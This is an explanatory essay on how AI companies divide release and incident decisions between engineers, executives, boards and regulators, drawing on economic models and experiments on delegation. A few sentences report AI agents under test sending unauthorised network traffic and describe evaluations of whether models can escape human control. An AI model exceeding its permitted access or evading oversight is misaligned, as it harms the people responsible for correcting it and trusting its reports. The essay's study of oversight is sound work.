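# AI oversight by decision-makers far from the system's operation

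## Who decides about AI systems and who knows them

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide whether to let people use it and, if the model later misbehaves, whether to keep it running. The engineers who built the model, the evaluators who tested it and the operators who monitor it know the most about it, but the decision usually belongs to a chief executive, a board of directors or, in some matters, a regulator. On 30 November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Hospitals, banks, airlines and space agencies divide knowledge and authority in much the same way, and researchers have studied the results there for far longer than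 in AI companies.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), distinguishes two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often goes to whoever holds the information. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the matter will tend to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The paper opens with a chain of such relationships, in which shareholders have limited control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects.

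In an AI company, the relevant information is mostly operational context, meaning detailed, current knowledge of how a system behaves. The people who build, test or run the system have this knowledge, and they never write much of it down. For example, an engineer may know that a safety test failed twice last week because of a network fault, then passed on the third run with an odd-looking result, but the test report will show only a pass.

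Two kinds of decision draw on this knowledge. A release decision settles whether, when and under what conditions an AI system becomes available, inside or outside the company. An incident decision is made while something may be going wrong, and the options are to continue, pause, roll back to an earlier version, notify others or restart. There is usually time to compile evidence and hold a meeting before a release, but an incident decision may have to be made within an hour and with incomplete information.

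### From testing to release

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures to follow an imaginary model through them. The main document is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), issued on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Other steps come from the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Some of these details may change, because the company was already rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

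The engineers who train a model are the first to know it. They have seen which training runs went wrong, what they patched, and which odd behaviours came and went. Evaluators then test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or escape human control, since these abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The tests measure these dangers indirectly, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that may mean a model has reached a higher tier of risk.

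Interpreting a test score still takes a lot of judgement. Better prompting or better software around a model can bring out abilities that a test missed, so OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because staff could not rule it out. The operational context behind a score includes how hard the evaluators tried and what they suspect another week of testing would have found.

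By the time a chief executive considers whether to release an AI system, other people have already made many of the choices that will shape that decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Engineers and evaluators presumably make most of these choices, and they exercise real authority in doing so.

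The company may also use the model internally before offering it to anyone else. This is also a release decision, but outsiders know much less about how companies make it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases while their rules for internal ones remain obscure, and cites researchers who suspect that such rules may be largely absent. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around the people and tools overseeing it.

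The test results next go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior safety staff. The group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, but company leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice. If leadership accepts the remaining risk, the company records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would stop holding. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, sits above the executives. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave this committee the power to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. But leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests, as OpenAI explained when it made the committee independent. The directors therefore depend, at least in part, on the executives' account of the model when deciding whether to delay its release.

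The regulator comes last and knows the least about the particular model. OpenAI's framework lists legal duties to assess, document and report, but none to wait for an official's approval before release.

### When something may be going wrong

Suppose an alarm goes off after the model has been in use for a month. It may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or a journalist, all of which OpenAI names as channels. The first person to deal with it is typically an on-call responder, an engineer whose turn it is to answer alarms. The responder can see what the system is doing now and what changed that afternoon, but may know little about how colleagues trained the model or what the company has promised its customers.

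OpenAI's incident plan sets out how staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its root cause, scope and impact, and the company checks whether the law requires it to tell the authorities. The public framework does not specify who may switch off a deployed model or who must approve a restart.

A responder who lacks the right to act must escalate, which means passing a concern or a decision to someone with more formal authority. In September 2026, OpenAI added an escalation route for cases in which its own models misbehave. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The teams assign each case to one of three tracks. Publication is due within six business days if the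 case is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation, while more complex cases take longer. An employee who wants an incident made public but is overruled by colleagues can take the matter to senior leadership. The route governs what the company discloses and does not determine whether the system keeps running.

Stop authority is the right of a person close to the system to halt it without asking first. The standard example is the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished. A company that gives its responders this right is delegating, which means handing a decision to someone lower down or outside the company, whether or not the company can take it back. Some incident decisions are too large for this, and no one would expect the engineer on the night shift to make them alone. For example, eWeek reported that in August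 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Four kinds of distance

A decision-maker can be far from an AI system in at least four ways. The first is rank, meaning the number of levels between the person who decides and the people who work with the system. People at each level shorten the news they pass up and may have reasons to soften it. The second is technical skill, meaning the gap between the decision-maker and someone who could open a test log and see that a result looks wrong. The third is an organisational boundary. Regulators, outside directors and independent evaluators are separate from the company's staff, so they see what the company lets them see. The fourth is time, because the system may change or the harm may spread between observation and decision.

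A person can be close to an AI system in one respect and far from it in another. A chief executive who trained as a researcher may easily follow an evaluation report, yet be at the top of the hierarchy and not have run a model personally for years. Zico Kolter, the first chair of OpenAI's independent board committee, directed the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, so he was close in skill but outside the company. OpenAI seated him with a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of another technology firm. The on-call responder is close in time but low in rank. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. These reviewers may match the company's evaluators in skill, but they depend on the access they receive.

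Time is the easiest of the four kinds of distance to overlook. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but its wider significance became clear only with an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies ought to measure and publish this kind of delay, which here was two months. The engineers were presumably close to the system in rank, skill and organisation, but the delay still occurred. The same paper points to a slower version of the problem in AI agents that run on a standing instruction. The agent keeps acting after the person who set it up has moved to another job, possibly leaving no one who knows what the instruction was for.

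The kind of distance matters because a remedy for one kind may not help with another. A board that recruits a machine-learning professor can interpret the evidence better, but it will still be relying on old information if its briefing is three weeks old.

### Why companies and laws place authority high

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an AI system is real only if identifiable people have information, authority, independence and time. Placing the decision high in the organisation, or outside it, tends to give decision-makers more independence but less information. There are good reasons to accept this trade-off.

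Accountability is one reason to have senior people make these decisions. A decision that could hurt many strangers should have an owner whom others can question afterwards, and that person should be senior enough to be credibly held responsible. Naming a junior engineer as the person who approved a dangerous release would not satisfy a public inquiry, and the engineer could easily become a scapegoat. But seniority alone does not ensure that a decision has an owner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies on criteria including whether they name an owner for each key risk, have a management-level risk committee and set rules for go/no-go decisions. One company scored 90% for its committee and 0% for risk owners. Judging by their titles, the committee's four members (two heads of responsible AI, a head of technology risk and the general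 counsel) did not build or run models.

Executives can also see what is happening across teams. An engineer knows one model well, while someone higher up may hear that another product has the same fault, or that the security staff are worried about something the model's builders don't know about. OpenAI's delay between May and July supports this argument, since being close to the traffic was not enough to understand it.

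People who have worked on a project for a year want it to ship. They have a deadline, and they have explained away the project's oddities so often that they may have stopped noticing them. NASA therefore has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check the software that astronauts' lives depend on. This is a strong argument for oversight by outsiders but a weaker one for oversight by executives, because distance from the project does not protect them from pressure that begins at the top. A chief executive is free of the team's deadline but answers to investors, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors in the leading AI companies are betting on speed.

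The law also places duties on companies and so, in practice, on the people who direct them. At OpenAI, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California act, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the most serious risks for European purposes. Directors with such a duty have good reason to keep final decisions for themselves. Company practice and law have also influenced each other. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Policies of this type later served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

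### What would show that distance does harm

When a release approved by a distant official goes badly and engineers turn out to have had doubts, that does not by itself show that the official decided badly. Suppose a board approves twenty releases, each well worth making and each with an independent 5% chance of serious failure that nobody could have reduced. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even a board that decided perfectly would probably have a serious failure to explain, and in any large company somebody will have had doubts about the release.

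Comparing the records of distant and close deciders does not show who decides better either, because the hard cases are sent upwards. If engineers settle the easy questions and executives get the rest, the executives' decisions will turn out worse even if they decide better. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar problem with surgeons, one of whom keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick. They would have reviewers ignore the outcome and judge whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. Those are sensible tests of conduct, but they work best on warnings that somebody wrote down. A chief executive could pass all four and still approve a bad release because nobody thought to ask the engineer who knew the fact that mattered.

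A convincing case against distant decision-making has to show three things. First, someone close to the system knew something relevant before the decision, or could easily have found it out. Second, this knowledge did not reach the decision-maker, or arrived in a form the decision-maker could not use or did not believe. Third, someone closer, working under their own deadlines and loyalties, would probably have chosen better. Critics of remote management tend to skip the third condition. Evidence in favor of distance would be a case in which the team wanted to go ahead, a distant official refused, and the refusal was right. Such cases are hard to find because people rarely investigate disasters that did not happen.

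No single kind of evidence meets all these demands. Economic models show when separating authority from information should hurt and when it should help, given their assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. In experiments, researchers can establish causes by assigning authority and knowledge at random, but the participants are usually volunteers who have little at stake and only an afternoon's experience of the task. Field studies of hazardous work cover real experts and real danger, but the observers cannot hold everything else equal. Accident inquiries can use documents and testimony to establish who knew what on which day, but investigators start from a disaster and already know the outcome. Company policies and laws show who has formal authority but provide little evidence of who has real authority. The public record of AI decisions covers the subject directly, but it is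 short, the companies wrote much of it, and it may omit releases that sceptical executives quietly held back.

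## Formal models of separating authority from information

The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that people close to operations could not pass some of their knowledge up to a central authority. He was writing about the central planning of whole economies, and he conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But the panel would lack knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing half idle or a surplus stock that could cover a break in supplies. A central authority works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. A pass rate on a safety test likewise lumps runs together, including any that passed with an odd-looking result.

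Hayek concluded that such decisions should go to the "man on the spot", but he thought this solved only part of the problem, because the man on the spot also has to fit his decision into the larger system. In a market he can do this by watching prices. When the price of tin rises, a manufacturer can use less of it without knowing why it has become scarce. An engineer at an AI company has no comparable signal for how worried the security staff are about another product. Hayek also left aside the possibility that the man on the spot and the central authority want different things. Most of the later models are about that conflict.

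### Who takes the trouble to find out

Aghion and Tirole model a superior and a subordinate, here a director and a team, who must choose one project or none. There are at least three projects, and they look alike until somebody investigates. At least one is bad enough that neither side wants to pick blindly. The director gets B from her favourite project and αB from the team's favourite. The team gets b from its own favourite and βb from the director's. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two sides' interests agree.

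Each side decides how hard to investigate. The director learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the team does so with probability e. Both pay a cost that climbs faster and faster as they try to become more certain. Suppose the director keeps formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not but the team is, she approves whatever it proposes. The expected payoffs are:

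- Director: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − cost of E
- Team: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − cost of e

Now suppose she hands the decision over for good. An informed team picks its own favourite, and an uninformed team takes her suggestion if she has one:

- Director: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B − cost of E
- Team: e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − cost of e

When the director keeps authority, the team gains from its work only if her own investigation fails, so the return on a little more effort is (1 − E)b. The more she investigates, the smaller this return and the less the team investigates. Under delegation, the return rises to (1 − βE)b because she can no longer overrule the team, so the team investigates more and the director less.

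For example, let B and b both equal 1, let α and β both equal 0.8, and let each side's cost be the square of its effort. If the director keeps authority, she becomes informed 37.5% of the time and the team about 31% of the time, and her expected payoff is 0.391. If she delegates, the two efforts swap and her expected payoff is 0.398, so delegation is slightly better for her. If α and β are 0.5 instead, she gets 0.327 by keeping authority and 0.296 by delegating.

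This argument applies to finding things out, not to catching people who break a known rule. Aghion and Tirole point out that more checking does improve behaviour when everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. A release process involves both kinds of work. An executive who checks whether the evaluators ran a required test will probably get more testing, but one who reopens every judgement they make may find that the evaluators stop investigating odd results.

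The director's formal authority also affects what the team tells her. Suppose the team has an early lead that would make her investigation easier. A subordinate team gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, that is, if the team would do better under an informed director than by relying on its own chance of getting its way. When interests diverge, it withholds the lead. At least in the basic model, a team that holds the decision itself loses nothing by sharing the lead. But if interests agree closely and explaining things takes effort, the subordinate team may share more, because an independent team that already knows the answer has no use for the director's help.

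Aghion and Tirole's results suggest that a superior should keep decisions that matter greatly to her, decisions she cannot trust the subordinate to make, and decisions in fields she knows well from experience. Aghion and Tirole note that companies have traditionally centralised choices that affect other divisions or the whole firm's image. The release of a powerful AI model is important and affects others, which favours keeping the decision with a superior, but a director who has never worked with the model does not know it well.

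### Overload and urgency

As a director takes on more teams, she has less attention for each, so she learns less about each one and approves more of what it proposes. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, meaning that it has more teams than would be worthwhile if adding them didn't change anyone's behaviour. The extra teams are worthwhile because a director who has no time to interfere gives her teams a reason to investigate. Promising to spend less time on oversight would not work, since nothing would hold her to it.

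This favorable view of overload assumes that an uninformed director does no worse by approving a proposal than by doing nothing. That may be reasonable for a new product line, but some AI releases could do serious harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the serious projects would hurt the director. If the team can prove which one it is, she can withhold approval until the team has ruled that project out. An executive who understands little about a model can therefore still use formal authority well by refusing to sign until the team produces evidence. This works only for what economists call hard information, which the recipient can verify. A benchmark result may be hard, but an evaluator's suspicion that another week of testing would have revealed a problem is soft.

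Urgency also gives subordinates more real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the director can begin checking only when the proposal arrives, and the product becomes obsolete after a fixed time. Every day of checking costs a day of profit, and the chance of learning something new falls over time. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking and approves the proposal. If α is high enough, she approves it without checking. A team whose plan suits only itself might therefore want to submit it late, although a suspicious director could treat the lateness as a warning.

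In that version nothing happens until the director says yes, so a slow decision costs only money. During an incident, the AI system keeps running while she decides, so delay also causes harm, and she may follow the on-call responder's advice simply because nobody has time to question it.

### Authority on loan

Delegation in Aghion and Tirole's main model is irrevocable. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, object that delegation inside a firm cannot be. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and subordinates decide only as long as the boss lets them. A boss can promise not to interfere, but subordinates will believe the promise only if breaking it would leave the boss worse off.

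Suppose a boss has informally promised not to overrule subordinates. Breaking the promise gains the boss an amount G today but costs V every year afterward in lost initiative. With a yearly discount rate r, the boss keeps the promise as long as G is less than V/r. For instance, if the initiative is worth $5 million a year and the discount rate is 10%, the boss keeps the promise when overruling would gain less than $50 million. A major model launch could easily be worth more than that. An informal promise of stop authority is therefore likely to hold on ordinary days but fail when a stop would be most expensive.

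A company can strengthen the promise by making it harder for the director to reverse the team's decisions. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the team acts without prior approval and the director can intervene afterwards, but only with difficulty. She therefore does so only when a great deal is at stake, and the team keeps most of its initiative. This suits decisions that can be undone. If an engineer stops a system by mistake, the director can restart it, but she cannot recall a model once strangers have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The arrangement is therefore a much better argument for delegating the right to stop a system than for delegating the right to release a model.

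### What a biased team can credibly report

Instead of accepting the team's proposal or imposing her own, the director could ask the team what it knows and then decide for herself. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information gets through when the expert wants something slightly different from the decision-maker. The expert observes a number and sends a message about it. In equilibrium, the message reveals only which interval the number lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative the message. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

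*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) sets out the simplest case in full. Ottaviani had financial advisers in mind, but the same algebra fits a director deciding how widely to release an AI model and a team that wants to ship it. Let x be the release size that is best for the director, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the team knows x. If the director chooses a release of size a, she loses (a − x)². The team would prefer x + b, so it loses (a − x − b)². The bias b is how much wider a release the team wants than the director in every case, perhaps because it has a deadline or has got used to the model's oddities. In some cases the team would choose a release above 1, which is wider than is ever best for the director.

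If the director believed every number she heard, the team would add b to the truth, so she cannot trust exact numbers. She can believe a vaguer message if the team has no reason to lie about it. Suppose b = 0.1 and the team says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. She chooses the middle of the lower interval, c/2, if she hears "low", and the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2, if she hears "high". A team whose true value is exactly c must be indifferent between the two words, so the release it wants, c + 0.1, must be halfway between her two choices. That gives c = 0.3, and her choices are 0.15 and 0.65.

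When x is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length L and she picks the middle, her average squared error is L²/12. Since x falls in that interval with probability L, the interval adds L³/12 to her expected loss. The two intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so her expected loss from listening is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. A third message would not help, because each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, and three such intervals do not fit between 0 and 1.

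If she delegates, the team always chooses x + 0.1 and she loses 0.1², or 0.010, which is a third of what she loses by listening. The vague message can also hurt the team. A model whose best release is 0.35 falls in the "high" range and gets 0.65, although even the team wanted only 0.45.

With a bias of 0.3 the result reverses. The dividing line would have to be below zero, so no message is credible. The director picks 0.5 and has a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, while delegating would give her a loss of 0.3², or 0.090.

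Ottaviani also covers a mixed arrangement, which dates back to work by the economist Bengt Holmström. The director sets a ceiling in advance and lets the team choose anything below it. The best ceiling is 1 − b, and her loss is then b² − (4/3)b³ for biases up to 0.5.

| Team's bias b | Loss if the director listens, then decides | Loss if she delegates | Loss if she delegates under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
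| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The director does better by delegating to the team than by listening to it whenever the team can credibly communicate anything. Delegation is also better for biases between 0.25 and about 0.289, where the director cannot believe anything the team says. This is because a team that decides for itself uses everything it knows, even if it is biased.

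Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar result in a more general setting. A superior should delegate rather than ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. If the director already knows x to within a range of 0.2, her expected loss from picking the middle of that range is only 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, so she has no reason to delegate to a team with a bias of 0.1. A director who learns more about AI systems therefore has a stronger case for keeping the decision.

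Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. This is relevant to boards that can block a release plan but cannot draft one. A team that expects a veto has reason to propose what will pass, so its proposal carries less information. A ceiling fixed beforehand avoids this problem because the team cannot change it by what it says. The closest equivalent in AI policy is a rule that forbids certain releases until specified protections are in place. However, the director has to know how biased the team is to set the ceiling correctly.

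### Why a second approval may add nothing

Many companies require several approvals in sequence. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modelled honest reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. A project needs every reviewer's approval in a hierarchy, but only one approval in what they call a polyarchy.

Suppose that each reviewer passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. In a hierarchy, where two independent reviewers must both approve, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the safe systems and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the unsafe ones pass. If either reviewer can approve alone, 99% of the safe systems and 36% of the unsafe ones pass. Compared with a single reviewer, the hierarchy releases a fifth as many unsafe systems but blocks another 9% of the safe ones.

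Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how many of the systems are unsafe. If 95% of the systems are safe, the second reviewer blocks about 8.6 safe systems and 0.8 unsafe ones in every hundred. The review is then worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about eleven times as much harm as a safe release does good. That would be true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not of a new autocomplete feature. Reviewers' time also costs money, and *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes that cost in calculating how many reviewers an organisation should have.

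The improvement from 20% to 4% depends on the two reviewers judging independently. If the second reviewer always follows the first one's recommendation, the pair pass 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones, the same as a single reviewer. If the second reviewer follows that recommendation half the time and assesses the system independently the other half, 12% of the unsafe systems pass, three times as many as with full independence.

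Even reviewers who don't defer to each other may not be independent, because they read the same report. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe systems: 10% look safe in the report because the tests missed the dangerous ability, and the reviewer misses the other 10% through their own errors. Adding a second careful reviewer then lowers the share missed only to about 11%, and no number of further reviewers could bring it below 10%. A distant board that sees only the executives' summary is in this position, and would do more good by commissioning its own test than by reading the summary more carefully.

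Sah and Stiglitz show that a reviewer in a hierarchy should rationally be less strict than one whose approval is enough on its own, because the lower reviewer knows that someone else will check and the upper one knows that someone already has. This does no harm if both actually check. But if, for example, the first reviewer is less strict and passes 35% of unsafe systems while the second approves everything, the company would have been safer with one strict reviewer.

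Sah and Stiglitz prove that letting any one reviewer veto a project produces the same decisions as requiring all of them to approve it, apart from coordination costs. By this logic, OpenAI's board committee, which can delay a release, acts as one more approver. But if a reviewer never looks at a project, it stops under the approval rule and can go ahead under the veto rule.

### When coordination favours the centre

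The models so far concern one decision at a time. Executives often justify their authority by saying that they can see across teams. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, tested that argument in a model with two divisions. Each division's manager knows the local conditions and wants a decision that fits them, but both divisions lose money if their decisions are too far apart. Similarly, when two products run on the same AI model, each team wants it adjusted to its own users, but the company pays for every difference between versions.

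Under decentralisation, the managers talk to each other and each makes one decision. Under centralisation, both report to headquarters, which makes both decisions and cares only about total profit. The managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because each manager's aims are closer to those of headquarters than to those of the other division. Headquarters also coordinates better, but the divisions always adapt better to local conditions.

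Alonso and colleagues show that leaving decisions to local managers can be better than centralising them even when coordination matters a great deal. As coordination becomes more important, managers who report to headquarters expect it to impose a compromise, so each exaggerates the local case more and headquarters learns less. Managers who decide for themselves exaggerate less and listen to each other more, because they can see that they depend on each other.

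Centralisation works better than decentralisation only if coordination matters enough and the managers strongly favour their own divisions. Each manager puts weight λ on their own division and 1 − λ on the other. If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, decentralisation works better however important coordination is. Alonso and colleagues illustrate this with General Motors, whose president Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while the division managers kept their authority.

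The executive's wider view is therefore a good reason for central authority when teams depend on each other but care mainly about their own problems. This may well be true of AI companies whose product teams compete for computing power and launch dates. If the teams already care about each other's problems, regular meetings between them may work better than an executive's ruling.

### Where the assumptions matter

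These models all evaluate a decision by what the superior wants. In AI oversight the public also has an interest, and the superior may be the one rushing the release. Suppose that x is now the best release for the public, that the team's bias is 0.1, and that the chief executive's bias is 0.3. The public's expected loss is about 0.15 if the chief executive listens to the team and then decides, and 0.01 if the team decides. The case for placing authority above the team therefore depends on the superior wanting what the public wants, which seniority alone does not guarantee.

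In the worked case, errors in both directions are also equally bad. If releasing too widely is ten times as bad as releasing too narrowly by the same amount, a director with no advice will choose about 0.24 instead of 0.5. Delegation then beats her unaided choice only for biases below about 0.14, half the earlier limit. Dessein (2000), in a working-paper version of the 2002 article, likewise says that the benefits of delegation depend partly on the superior's aversion to risk. The stronger results in favour of delegation therefore suit ordinary product decisions better than decisions that could end in catastrophe.

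The director in the worked case knows the team's bias exactly, but in practice she has to guess it, and a team may not know its own. When the bias varies, the expected loss from delegation is the variance of the bias plus the square of its average. Delegating to a team with an average bias of 0.1 is still better than a blind guess as long as the standard deviation is below about 0.27. Above that, the director should decide herself, even though the team is only slightly biased on average.

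A superior may be able to change an agent's bias by choosing whom to appoint. *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government* (2008) notes that if she can find an agent who shares her preferences exactly, it no longer matters which of them decides. The paper also considers superiors whose best plan no longer looks best to them when the time comes to carry it out, which gives them a reason to appoint someone with different preferences. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who expects to be tempted to take too much risk on launch day could appoint a more cautious person as head of safety.

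A director can also consult more than one expert. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) shows that when the question has several dimensions, she can then generally learn everything, even if the experts are badly biased. Roughly, she relies on each expert only for the part of the question where their interests match hers. A product team and a security team with different biases could therefore be more useful together than one impartial-sounding report. But Battaglini assumes that the experts all know the same facts. In the two-division model, each manager knows something the other does not, and Alonso and colleagues find that full honesty is then impossible. Much operational context is also known to only one person, because often only one engineer was watching.

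The worked case does not account for time. At a bias of 0.3, the director gains only 0.090 − 0.083, or less than 0.007, by keeping the decision. If the loss from waiting for her answer is greater than that, she should let the team decide. That loss may be negligible for a release planned over months, but it could easily outweigh the team's bias for an incident that spreads by the hour.

The models also assume that directors discount the advice they hear. Ottaviani considers the case where some directors are naive and simply follow the advice. An adviser who cannot tell naive directors from sophisticated ones will exaggerate by more than the true bias. If half of the directors are naive and the bias is 0.1, the adviser overstates by 0.2. The sophisticated directors subtract 0.2 and learn the truth. The naive ones lose 0.040, four times their loss from openly delegating. The share of real directors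 who are naive cannot be derived from the model, but experimenters can put people in the role and observe what they do.

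## Experiments on authority, delegation and speaking up

The economists' models describe bosses and subordinates who calculate well and care only about the outcome. To find out how real people behave, experimenters have randomly assigned people to these roles and paid them according to the results. In a company, the people in charge would also get the harder cases, but random assignment prevents this.

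### Keeping a decision that would pay to give away

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. Most of their 504 participants were students in Zurich. A boss and a subordinate saw 36 cards on a screen. One card was face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the boss's favourite, one was the subordinate's favourite and the other 33 paid nothing.

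The boss first chose whether to keep the right to pick a card or give it to the other player for that round. Each player then privately chose how hard to search, from 0 to 100%, which set their chance of learning what every card was worth. The cost of searching rose from about 0.06 points for a 5% chance to 25 points for certainty. Finally, the player without authority recommended a card and the player with authority picked one. Players changed partners after each of the ten rounds.

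Players earned 40 points from their own favourite. The other player's earnings from it varied between groups, from 35 points when the players' interests agreed closely to 20 when they did not. In theory, a boss should always delegate when the subordinate's favourite gives the boss 35 points and never when it gives 20.

| Boss gets from subordinate's favourite | Subordinate gets from boss's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Boss's earnings if she kept authority | Boss's earnings if she delegated |
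|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Most bosses who should have kept authority did. Most who should have delegated also kept it, and they earned much less than the bosses who delegated.

The 100% prediction is a harsh standard, because by the theory's own figures delegating in the third row is worth 24.0 points and keeping authority 23.3, so a boss who trusted the theory had little to gain by delegating. The bosses who delegated may also have differed from the others, since they chose to do so. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked each boss how hard she expected the subordinate to search with and without authority. Based on those expectations, delegating would have earned the boss more in 68% of the third-row cases where she kept authority,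 and in 92% of such cases in the fourth row. Practice helped, but in a version with fifty rounds and a larger gain from delegating, bosses still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

Authority also affected how hard people searched, and by more than the theory predicts. In the fourth row, the theory predicts that a subordinate will search at 35% under a boss who keeps authority and at 55% after receiving it. The actual averages were about 17% and 65%. Subordinates in that group did not search at all half the time, although a small chance of learning the cards would have cost them almost nothing. They seem to have understood the game, because people who gave up as subordinates searched at least as hard as the others when they had authority. Resentment does not explain the low effort either, because subordinates searched about as much as before when a computer's coin toss decided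 who had authority.

Subordinates expected the boss to search very hard, which made their own search less worthwhile. On average they searched about as much as those expectations justified, but a large minority didn't search at all and a smaller group searched too much. An evaluator at an AI company who stopped working would lose the job. If evaluators there are discouraged in a similar way, they are more likely to run the required tests but not pursue an odd result.

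People seem to keep authority partly because they dislike being overruled. When a boss has delegated and the subordinate picks his own favourite card, her payoff is the same whether or not she knew which card was best for her. But bosses who had known, and had watched the subordinate pick another card, were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round than bosses who had known nothing. In another version of the experiment, a boss who delegated could not search or recommend a card, so she could not be overruled. Bosses delegated 67% of the time in that version and 41% of the time in a comparable one where they could be overruled. Regret is a plausible explanation, since an informed boss can see what she gave up.

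A third of the decisions stayed with the boss even when nobody could overrule them. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value deciding for its own sake. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from a subordinate before delegating a decision. Each answer implied two gambles, one from keeping the decision and one from delegating it, that the participant considered equally good. Participants later priced the same two gambles as lotteries, with no decision attached. Someone who cares only about money should price them equally. Most participants put a higher price on the gamble from delegating, which means they had been demanding extra money to give up the decision.

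These results give reason to doubt executives who say they keep decisions purely for the company's sake. Some of them may like deciding, or dread watching someone else decide wrongly. But the results do not show that AI executives hold too much authority. In the card game, as in the basic model behind it, an informed subordinate never proposes anything worse for the boss than doing nothing, so an executive who keeps a decision to guard against a harmful release is not making the participants' mistake.

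### Power and advice

Ottaviani's model left open how many directors naively follow advice. In the card game, bosses who had learned nothing followed the subordinate's recommendation 94% of the time, which was sensible because an informed subordinate's proposal was always better than the alternative. A chief executive reading a safety report, by contrast, has probably already formed an opinion.

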